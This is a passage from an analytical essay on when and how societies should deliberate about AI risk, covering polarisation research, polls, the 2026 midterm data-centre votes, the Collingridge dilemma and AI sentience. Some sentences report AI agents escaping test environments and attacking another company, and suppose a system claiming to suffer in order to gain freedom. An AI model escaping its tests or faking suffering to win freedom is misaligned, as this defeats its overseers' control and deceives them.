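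In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan's team gave some of roughly 1,800 Americans a short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks, and gave the rest none. The team also measured everyone's worldview on two scales, one from approval of hierarchy to a preference for equality, and the other from individualism to a belief in collective responsibility.

Among people who had not read the account, about 60% of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism saw more benefit than risk, as did about 60% of those who favoured equality and collective responsibility. Among people who had read it, the figure was above 80% for the first group and below a quarter for the second. Both groups read the same text, but each seems to have given more weight to the part that suited its general attitude to industry.

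The experiment also explained the poll results. People who had sought out information about nanotechnology on their own tended to be people who already liked new technology. Similar self-selection makes Field's survey of AI experts harder to interpret.

Kahan's participants read balanced information on their own and then answered questions, without hearing anyone else's reasons or having to defend their own. His result is evidence against the belief that accurate, even-handed information is enough to keep people from dividing, but he did not test what happens when people deliberate.

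Kahan also has an explanation for why many technologies never divide people in this way. In a 2013 article in *Science*, he compared two vaccines against viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. American health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, and most states later required it for school with little argument. Parents usually heard of it from their child's doctor.

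The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine became available in 2006, at first only for girls and young women, and its manufacturer lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore first heard of it in news reports about a political fight. Nearly all the proposed requirements failed, and for years far fewer children received the HPV vaccine than the hepatitis B vaccine.

Two cases cannot settle the matter. Babies receive the hepatitis B vaccine, so their parents don't have to think about a daughter's sex life, and that difference alone might explain much of the contrast. But Kahan and his colleagues had already tested part of their explanation in an experiment in which fictional experts argued for and against the HPV vaccine. Readers divided more sharply when each expert seemed to hold the values they expected of that side, and less sharply when the experts' apparent values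 were swapped.

Some campaigners on AI seem to have drawn the same lesson. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington in September 2026. The headline speakers were Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, so a voter who distrusts one of them has a fair chance of trusting the other.

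### Correcting false beliefs, or preventing them

In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, yet many still brought up the paint and gas when they had to explain features of the fire. Corrections worked better if they supplied another cause, because readers could then replace the false one.

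Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, applied this research to AI in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). He argued that preventing false beliefs is especially valuable because they are hard to correct. He suggested educating prominent people before they speak on the subject, damaging the reputations of those who spread falsehoods, and drawing the media towards constructive debates. For false beliefs that have already spread, he recommended building expert consensus, addressing the motives that make a falsehood attractive, and explaining the error along with the correction.

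The warehouse result suggests that a correction to the story of GPT-4 hiring a human would work better if it mentioned the researchers' instructions, which explain why the model did it. Only calling the story misleading would leave people wondering about the cause.

Baum's plan is harder to follow where nobody knows the truth. The origin of the GPT-4 story is on record, but people still dispute whether a superintelligence would resist correction. In 2018 someone might have defended "AI systems will not break out of their test environments" as a truth against alarmists, but OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in July 2026. Early correction is safest for claims about what happened in a test or what a word means. Correcting forecasts early could entrench one camp's opinion before the evidence comes in.

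### Discourse impairment, and the case for politics

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat bad discussion as a source of danger in its own right, so false beliefs and party quarrels matter beyond their effect on opinion polls. They sort the ways AI could lead to extinction into two tiers. The first covers events in which somebody deploys a misaligned "prepotent" AI, one that would transform the world on a vast scale and that people could not stop. This might happen because developers failed to coordinate or did not recognise what they had built, or because someone released it on purpose.

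The second tier covers hazardous social conditions, which make such events more likely. Critch and Krueger list four: unsafe development races, economic displacement of people by machines, human enfeeblement, and an impaired ability to discuss existential safety, which they call discourse impairment. Discourse impairment does its damage indirectly. An engineer who suspects that a system is misaligned needs colleagues who will take the suspicion seriously, and rival laboratories cannot agree on a precaution if any of them would be ridiculed for mentioning it.

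Critch and Krueger's preface says that fiction had popularised the idea of extinction through AI before researchers seriously examined it, and that sensational press coverage put some academics off the subject. In 2020 they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed it explicitly at length. They offer this history as one likely reason for the gap, among several, and do not measure its effect. It is still a plausible case of a first framing doing lasting harm, even among specialists, who might have been expected to be less influenced by fiction.

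The open letters of 2023 made it much less embarrassing to talk about AI risk. Party loyalty could still impair discussion by making a worry about AI sound like a statement of support for a party. A Republican engineer might then keep quiet for fear of sounding like a Democrat.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) argue in *Creating certainty where there is none* that politicising AI can be a gain because it opens the technology to democratic dispute. They define an issue as politicised when it becomes prominent, more people join the argument, and opinions move apart. Some division is therefore part of opening a subject to people who aren't specialists.

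Garibay-Petersen and colleagues add the condition that the dispute must help citizens take part, and they think the current one often makes that harder. They examined 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release: 13 by enthusiasts, ten by people who expect catastrophe, five by critics of both, and three that presented several views. Many of the texts compared human and machine intelligence as if they were the same kind of thing. Bill Gates, for instance, predicted a system that could do everything a human brain can, without practical limits on memory or speed. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues reply that popular language models do not even learn from their conversations, because their weights stay fixed after training.

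Their objection to language that gives AI agency matters more for democracy. "Rogue agents attacked Hugging Face" fairly describes what happened in July 2026, but it leaves out the company that built the agents and ran the test, and voters can regulate only the company. The texts also made assumptions about time that left little room for democratic intervention, because citizens have nothing to decide if a technology is certain to arrive on a given date.

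The sample was chosen to represent known camps, and reading texts cannot show how the public responds to them. But the argument does correct the fear that party division is harmful in itself. Parties are supposed to disagree openly about how much risk to accept. Discussion suffers when people assert or deny the danger because of who else does, and the remedy is better public argument rather than private argument among experts.

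### Which danger to mention first

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises campaigners who want the public to act on AI risk not to lead with extinction. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk; Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State; and Rowan Emslie works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as members of the AI safety community who want voters to demand regulation, and their paper argues for a strategy and reports a test of it.

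On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

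Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. The researchers add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the public warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

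The ranking is probably right about what grabs people, but it cannot show that talk of extinction is "ineffective", as the paper claims, because the method only measures how messages compare with each other. Respondents had to choose the best and worst of four messages, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to write to their representative.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, in which a speaker says that an AI therapist made him doubt what was real, did very badly. Without it, the theme's average rises to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A different writer might have produced better or worse lines about extinction. The ranking also varied by age, with adults under 25 putting existential risk fourth of the six. People may also choose a message on a screen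 without acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries about AI. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm such as bias, or a benefit, and then measured their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

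This is direct evidence against the Distraction Argument, which Swoboda and colleagues had criticised mainly by citing investment figures and legislation. It covers only part of that argument, though, because people can take on a new worry without giving up another, while a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on loss of control cannot use the same afternoon to discuss hiring software. The experiments also measured concern soon after people had read the headlines, and Chong and Druckman's results suggest that such effects fade.

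The two findings are compatible, because people can worry about both kinds of danger and still pick the more immediate one when forced to choose. A campaigner with thirty seconds of air time has to choose, but a citizen who follows the subject for a year has time to worry about both.

### Where the parties differ

In September 2026, Americans' party loyalties made surprisingly little difference to how likely they thought AI was to destroy humanity. In a Politico/Public First poll, which The Blaze breaks down by 2024 presidential vote, 17% on both the right and the left thought this almost certain. Another 17% on the right and 26% on the left saw a significant risk, and 27% and 29% saw a moderate one.

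Other polls from the same month found wider gaps. The Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, although most people in both parties want the government to keep it under human control. In YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, 45% of independents called the risks of AI very serious, a share between those of Democrats and Republicans.

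| Question | Democrats or the left | Republicans or the right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| At least a moderate risk that it will (Politico) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Worried about AI ending humanity (YouGov, liberals and conservatives) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
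| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

These gaps are small by American standards. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. CBS News concluded from its September poll that views of AI do not closely follow partisanship, and that optimists and pessimists are divided more clearly by whether they expect AI to take jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, before the summer's events, and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including most Democrats, Republicans and independents.

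The gap in worry about AI ending humanity has opened only since 2023, which makes the trend more worrying than the gap's current size. Kahan's opposed groups also agreed about nanotechnology before they read anything about it. In his experiment, the informed groups' views ended up on either side of the uninformed groups' views, whereas with AI only liberals' views have changed.

Voters often take their position on an unfamiliar subject from their party's leaders, whose signals political scientists call party cues. Trump gave a strong one in mid-September. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a conservative opinion column, reports approvingly that he had dismissed the panic over AI as a "hoax". If Republicans follow him, their concern should fall in later polls. It had not fallen by September, but they had had only a few days to hear him. The rise in concern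 among liberals could be a reaction to an administration that promotes AI, to the technology's effects on jobs and the environment, or to the warnings themselves, but the polls do not separate these causes.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress after a campaign in which AI was a prominent subject. AI appeared on ballots mainly through the issue of data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. These buildings need a great deal of electricity and water, and people live near them.

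The morning after the vote, Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, counted 41 data-centre measures in ten states, and about two dozen restrictive ones seemed to have passed. Fuller counts were more lopsided. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #85* reports that voters backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 cases with complete results. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

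Candidates ran on the issue too. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" in an advertisement and won a Senate seat in a state that Trump had carried three times. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after promising to halt construction until the state passed new rules. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack the "titans of Silicon Valley" for digging bunkers while they warned that their own product risked human extinction.

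Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for regulation, told Curi that voters had clearly shown they wanted rules for AI and data centres. The evidence that they want rules for data centres is much stronger than the evidence that they want rules for AI. In Ohio, a professor who had surveyed the state told Fox 2 Detroit that people in cities, suburbs and farming districts were equally concerned about electricity bills and the strain on the grid. Hinojosa's halt was to last until Texas had dealt with water, electricity, air and property rights. A person could support all these restrictions while dismissing the idea of superintelligence.

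The Center for AI Safety itself notes that campaigns against data centres have mostly been about the environment, noise and utility bills, and that some voters may simply dislike the influence of big technology companies' money. It finds it much harder to judge how much concerns about unemployment, harm to children or a loss of control affected anyone's vote. This caution deserves weight because the organisation published the 2023 statement on extinction and would benefit from claiming that voters had endorsed it.

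The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of AI, has the opposite interest but similar doubts. It points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. It also cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which fewer than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of 11 issues.

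In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, which seems to contradict this. But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and they named corruption and the cost of living more often. A survey in the spring had also found that many voters worried about AI without ranking it among their top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Even among those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten did not list it.

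Campaign spending is no better a guide to what voters thought. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, a pro-regulation funding group with money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. Leading the Future had a higher win rate because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway, and not because its message was more popular.

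The election supports Trippenbach and colleagues on one point, since a concrete, local harm got people to vote where an abstract one might not have. It also shows a drawback of leading with such a harm. They hoped that concern about everyday problems would create demand for measures against the larger risks, but voters who are angry about electricity bills want lower bills. The Center for AI Safety warns that companies blocked in one state will build in another, or abroad, and that more efficient algorithms can make models more capable without any new buildings. A householder and a safety researcher who both vote to "rein in AI" may be in merely verbal agreement, in Chalmers's terms, and their different aims would become clear if the power company lowered its prices.

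The campaign may also have changed how the parties line up. In the general election, $173 million was spent on advertisements about data centres, almost all of it on negative ones, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. For some voters this must have been their first sustained contact with AI as a political issue, and it came during a partisan fight, as it did with the HPV vaccine. The Cato Institute notes that in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to choose the Democrat.

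Opposition to data centres has not become a Democratic cause so far. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll from September in which about 60% of voters supported limits on them, regardless of party. The day after the election Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, even though the president had said that communities which reject data centres would end up "backwards and poor". Republican voters now get conflicting cues from politicians in their own party.

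## How early is too early

In the autumn of 2026, many American voters heard about AI from political candidates, and a campaign is a poor setting for working out what a word means. Starting the discussion years earlier would avoid that problem, but people would then know little about what the technology will do.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of controlling a technology's harms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early years, people can change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, changing it has become slow and expensive.

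*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to control as people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it and as groups form with an interest in keeping it. A town that has built its suburbs, shops and workplaces around the car cannot easily do without cars, however much its residents learn about exhaust fumes.

Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies they could correct later, rather than try harder to predict the future. He wanted them to keep several options open and prefer designs that still work when somebody has made a mistake. Many small production units leave more options than a few huge ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions about other technologies,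 even when they knew little about the one they were considering.

### A small model of timing

A simple model with invented numbers can make the dilemma more exact. Time, t, runs from 0, when a technology is only a proposal, to 10, when everybody depends on it. Freedom to change the technology falls steadily, as 1 − t/10, while knowledge of its effects rises, as t/10. The value of a discussion is the product of the two, because people need to know what to change and still be able to change it.

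For an empirical question, such as how many jobs a technology will destroy, the value is (t/10)(1 − t/10). This is zero at t = 0 and t = 10, and peaks at 0.25 when t = 5.

Conceptual questions are different because people can partly answer them before the technology exists. For example, people can see before superintelligence exists that they could lose control passively as well as actively. If half the necessary knowledge exists at the start, so that knowledge is 0.5 + 0.05t, the value is highest at t = 0, at 0.5, and falls afterwards.

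But a distinction people draw early may stop fitting the technology. In *Superintelligence*, for instance, Bostrom distinguished "oracles", which answer questions, from "genies", which carry out commands. A single language model now does both, depending on the software around it, so a rule for oracles would be hard to apply. Suppose a distinction drawn at t = 0 has an even chance of fitting, and this chance rises linearly to certainty at t = 10. Multiplying by 0.5 + 0.05t a second time to account for this moves the best moment to about t = 3.3, where the value is 0.30.

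| Kind of question | t = 0 | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 8 | Best moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | t = 5 |
| Conceptual, and the distinction keeps fitting | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.18 | t = 0 |
| Conceptual, but the distinction may stop fitting | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.16 | t ≈ 3.3 |

If the distinction may stop fitting, starting very late loses more value than starting very early. Starting at t = 0 loses about 16% of the best possible value, while waiting until t = 8 loses about 45%.

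These results depend on the numbers used. If the distinction keeps fitting, starting at once is best only when the share of initial knowledge is at least half. With a share of 30%, the best time to start would be about t = 2.9. Nobody has measured this share for any technology, so the model can show which facts a date would depend on but cannot give a date.

The model also treats discussion as a single event, although people can clarify a term early and revise it later. Freedom may disappear suddenly rather than steadily, for example when a company publishes an AI model's weights for anyone to download. Discussion can itself add knowledge by prompting research, or preserve freedom by persuading engineers to keep a design easy to correct. The model also leaves out any harm from talking early. Critics argue that early discussion wastes attention, that its participants judge a technology by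 values that will not last, and that their warnings can speed up the technology's development.

### Nordmann's case against speculation

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised how ethicists discussed nanotechnology and human enhancement. He objected to arguments that begin with "if" and a merely possible technology, and end with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of such an argument, the possibility has become a supposed fact.

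One of his examples concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop people from ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But accusing anyone who doubts today's anti-ageing research of being complicit in murder is unreasonable, because it assumes the research will succeed when nobody has shown that it can.

Extrapolation can also obscure the fact that a prediction is conditional. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute by concentrating, and about four years later they could send 40, or roughly five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, such devices might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann pointed out that the minutes gave no reason to expect that it would.

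He thought that ethical concern was a scarce resource, and that talk of reading thoughts drew it away from deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes were already changing patients' movements and moods as soon as they were switched on. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, without calling for an ethics of life under water.

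Nordmann's argument conflicts with Price's view that dismissing a risk of extinction requires a much stronger case than raising one. Nordmann considers reversing the burden of proof in this way a trick, and compares it to creationists demanding that biologists prove evolution absolutely. His example is Bostrom's 2006 argument that nobody could safely assume that human-level AI would not exist in 2050, so it was important to consider that people might build it within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously, and that people should first find out what current research can do.

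Price has a partial answer, since he relies on experts to identify credible dangers. But experts in 2007 had very little evidence about how anyone would build human-level AI, and the two philosophers would still disagree about how much evidence is enough when the whole species is at stake.

Events since 2007 have supported some of Nordmann's judgments and not others. Brain implants did not reach the speed of speech by 2020, although in 2023 two research teams reported speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Molecular manufacturing, the assembly of goods atom by atom, was another of his examples and still does not exist in the form its promoters imagined. His judgment of AI has held up less well. Nobody has shown that human-level AI will arrive by 2050, but it is hard to call the prospect incredible when a company's agents have escaped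 a test and attacked another company. A reader who followed his advice on every topic would have saved effort on molecular manufacturing but neglected AI for more than 15 years. His advice also depends on forecasts that can be wrong, because someone has to decide which futures are too incredible to discuss.

### Which speculation is worth the effort

Philosophers who defend speculation reply that Nordmann uses the wrong test. They argue that if ethicists discussed only present or likely developments, scientists would have no ethical guidance when deciding what to create. In their view, ethicists should work where their thinking can do the most good, which depends on a problem's stakes as well as its likelihood. A problem that exists today may therefore be too trivial to deserve much time.

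This is a good reply to the complaint about wasted attention, but it does not excuse presenting a possibility as a fact. Speculators can avoid that mistake by making clear that their claims are conditional and saying what would have to happen first. Attention is also scarcer in some places than in others, since a university with money for one ethicist must choose what that person studies.

Nordmann himself accepts some uses of improbable scenarios. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived, and learned something about knowledge without believing in the demon. Other writers draw similar lines:

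- Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts unrealistic examples in foundational moral philosophy if there is reason to think that moral principles should hold even in extreme circumstances. He finds them harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can do harm by diverting attention from urgent issues.
- Armin Grunwald gives speculation a place in "explorative philosophy", provided that nobody mistakes it for applied ethics.
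- An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School proposes a sliding scale, on which an inquiry should become more theoretical the more it has to guess about a technology's features.

All three positions support starting conceptual work before making practical recommendations. For example, a philosopher in 2008 could usefully have asked what it would mean to lose control of a machine, but would have had little basis for telling a legislature how quickly companies should report a loss of control.

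Theoretical definitions can end up in regulation. Researchers worked out "loss of control" largely as theory, but the term now determines what companies must assess under the EU code. Theorists should therefore say which cases their definitions are meant to cover.

Some AI ethicists propose limiting forecasts to futures within a "technological horizon", meaning those that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI systems and institutions. Within that horizon, they ask which features of a plausible next system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, and do not try to predict how everything will turn out. They think this work is most worthwhile when progress is fast, discoveries soon reach the public, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and somebody can still influence the result.

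AI agents illustrate the method. In 2025 it was unclear whether agents would remain too unreliable for most work, become as good with a computer as a competent person, or go far beyond that. Without knowing which would happen, an ethicist could still notice that if the big technology platforms supplied the agents, they would probably gain more power over their users.

It is much harder to say anything useful about a world in which AI has made every scientific discovery that people could want. Whether AI that transforms all of society lies inside the horizon depends on whether it will resemble present systems and whether it will arrive in a world much like the present one. The horizon moves as people learn more, so Nordmann's caution about AI was more reasonable in 2007, when no existing system offered a clear route to such a technology, than it would be today.

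Supporters of this approach cite research on discriminatory algorithms as a success. They argue that it showed how machine learning could reproduce bias before companies had used the technology everywhere, and so prevented much of the harm. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how much harm there would have been without the warnings. Some of the best-known work also studied products already on sale. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis products, which made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Their study is better evidence for testing products soon after they appear than for speculating about them beforehand.

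### Values that change along the way

*Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) extends Collingridge's dilemma from what people know about a technology's effects to the values by which they judge those effects. Before a technology arrives, nobody knows how it will change people's values. By the time its effects are clear, people may be judging it by standards it helped to create.

Kudina and Verbeek use the example of Google Glass, spectacles with a small display and a camera that Google began selling to early testers in 2013. They studied online discussions of the device to see what people meant by privacy as they reacted to it. They recommend a modest kind of anticipation, based on how people argue when they first meet a new technology rather than on guesses about what people will value decades later. In the timing model, this would mean starting a little after t = 0, when people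 have something to react to but little has been settled.

*Glass Half Empty* draws a different lesson from the same device, arguing that privacy law should lag behind technology. Writing, cameras and smartphones all made it harder to forget the past, and people adapted to them. A legislature that acts when a device first alarms people may make a permanent rule in response to alarm that would have faded.

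Adaptation is ambiguous evidence, though. People may stop objecting to cameras because they have found that cameras do little harm, or because they no longer remember what it was like to go out without being filmed. In either case, they would tell a pollster that they do not mind. Researchers could tell the two apart only if they knew what people wanted to protect before the cameras came, and why, so it is useful to record those reasons early even if lawmakers wait.

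This matters especially for passive loss of control. A generation that has always let machines choose its medical treatment and allocate its public spending might see nothing wrong with this. Its contentment could mean that earlier fears were exaggerated, or that people had lost interest in a kind of freedom their grandparents valued. Early deliberation can preserve the arguments for that freedom for the later generation, though it cannot settle which generation is right.

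### When a warning works as an advertisement

Anyone who warns that a technology could cause human extinction is also claiming that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Some listeners will want to stop it, but others may want to build it, or build it before someone less careful does.

Shane Legg founded DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In an interview the following year, he said AI was his number one risk for the century. According to the New York Times, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who had funded Yudkowsky's institute and became one of DeepMind's first investors.

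In February 2015 Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two men and several others announced OpenAI in December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, many of them worried about safety, founded Anthropic.

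In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing one of his fiercest critics, but the emails and the investment support his general point.

It is harder to tell how much the warnings sped up the technology. Many of the central advances came from researchers with other motives. In 2012 a University of Toronto team showed the power of large neural networks by winning an image recognition contest, and in 2017 Google researchers working on translation published the design behind today's language models. Without the warnings, somebody would probably have built similar systems, perhaps some years later. The founders' worries may also have led their companies to do more safety research than others would have. Warnings did draw some people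 into building AI, but the record doesn't show whether this made the world more dangerous.

The danger also depends on what early speakers talk about. A forecast that AGI is near and will bring great power gives ambitious people much more reason to hurry than an analysis of what "control" means does. That is another reason to begin with concepts, although a concept with an exciting name, such as "superintelligence", can also attract investors.

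### Who should speak first about sentient AI

Early deliberation could start among experts and spread to the public later, or it could include the public from the beginning. AI sentience, the capacity of an AI system to have experiences such as happiness or suffering, is a good test case because public opinion on it is still unsettled.

*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes two mistakes society could make. If people wrongly believe that AI systems are sentient, they may spend money protecting systems that have no welfare, or oppose safety measures as brainwashing. A dangerous system could also claim to suffer to gain more freedom. If people wrongly deny that AI systems are sentient, they may cause suffering on an enormous scale, since companies could run billions of copies.

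Even if people wait, they may not learn which mistake they are making. Caviola notes that theories of consciousness are multiplying rather than converging. A system's behaviour is also weak evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from human writing and can imitate expressions of feeling whether or not they feel anything. In the timing model, there is no reason to wait if knowledge isn't growing, because freedom falls in the meantime.

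The public's answers vary greatly with the question. In one study by Caviola and Ali Ladak, participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a friendly new colleague who seemed human in every way. They then learned that she was an AI and that experts all agreed she had feelings. Even so, 70% thought an ant was more sentient than Emma. Giving her a human-like robotic body, or describing her as an exact digital copy of a human brain, raised her ratings only slightly.

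People were much more open to the idea of AI having subjective experience in the abstract. In another survey, the median estimate among 750 Americans was a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. In the study with Ladak, 44% said AI could never have feelings, 25% thought it possible and 31% were unsure. Few of these people have had to defend an opinion on the subject, and many may change their minds once they live with the technology. Users of Replika, an AI companion app, already compared the removal of its erotic features to trouble in a real romance.

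Caviola would start the discussion in academic circles and widen it gradually. He fears that the question will otherwise become as rigidly political as abortion, and that early statements by experts may lock in public opinion before the experts know enough. A slow start would give specialists time to find their mistakes before many people take sides.

In *See-through Science*, a 2004 pamphlet from the British think tank Demos, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued for moving public engagement "upstream", to a stage when citizens could still influence which technologies scientists developed. Consultations usually came late and dealt mainly with safety, so citizens could not ask why anyone needed the technology, who would control it and who would benefit. On this view, if experts talk among themselves first, they will decide which questions count, and the public will later choose only among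 the answers.

Keeping early discussion among experts and inviting the public early both have practical problems. Experts cannot keep a subject to themselves. In June 2022, for example, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Inviting the public early does not guarantee it any influence. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that many such exercises have had little influence, while funders and companies made the important commitments elsewhere, often even earlier. Nordmann adds that citizens, like ethicists, can waste their time on fantasies. He criticised a later book that Wilsdon edited with Paul Miller for recommending upstream engagement on human enhancement before finding out which new abilities were coming.

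In the Emma study, people who heard that experts considered Emma sentient rated her only about five points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who heard no expert opinion. (The averages were 13.8 and 8.6, though Caviola's text seems to have them reversed.) If experts have so little influence, they are unlikely to make public opinion hard to change by speaking too soon, but discussing the questions privately first may not improve public opinion much either. However, this was a brief, hypothetical exercise, and experts who help write a law or a school curriculum could have far more influence. They can also set the agenda without persuading anyone, as the drafters of the EU's code did with its list of risks.

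An experiment could compare the two orders. Researchers could randomly assign some groups of citizens to hear experts' definitions and theories of sentience before discussing the subject, and others to list their own questions before hearing the experts. If the groups that heard the experts first raised fewer kinds of question, and kept to the experts' categories months later, Wilsdon and Willis would have good reason for concern. The results would support Caviola's order if the groups that started with their own questions divided more sharply along party lines, or held on to factual mistakes after hearing the evidence.

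The researchers would also have to check whether the citizens' additional questions were any good. They could have people judge, without knowing which group had produced each question, whether it raised an issue the experts had overlooked, such as who would be responsible for an AI companion after its owner died.

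## What early deliberation did for earlier technologies

Some attempts to think ahead about other technologies are old enough to judge. Five are worth comparing: recombinant DNA, embryo research, brain death, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. They differ in how early people deliberated, who took part, which conceptual question they settled, what rule followed and how long that rule lasted.

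### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. They also called for an international meeting on the hazards, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Biologists disagreed about the moratorium but kept to it, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

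In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA research. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the technique had no practical application yet. It was also too early to say how dangerous the research was, so the participants instead decided how well a laboratory must contain each kind of experiment. They considered both physical containment, using equipment such as safety cabinets and air locks, and biological containment, using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and the participants thought nobody should attempt the most dangerous ones.

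In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the idea of matching containment to risk into guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed suite, and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the transferred DNA going outside laboratory conditions. Anyone who wanted NIH money had to comply. From 1978 the NIH repeatedly relaxed the requirements, as experience failed to confirm the early fears, but it continued to match containment to risk. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's proposals as the model for the guidelines still in use.

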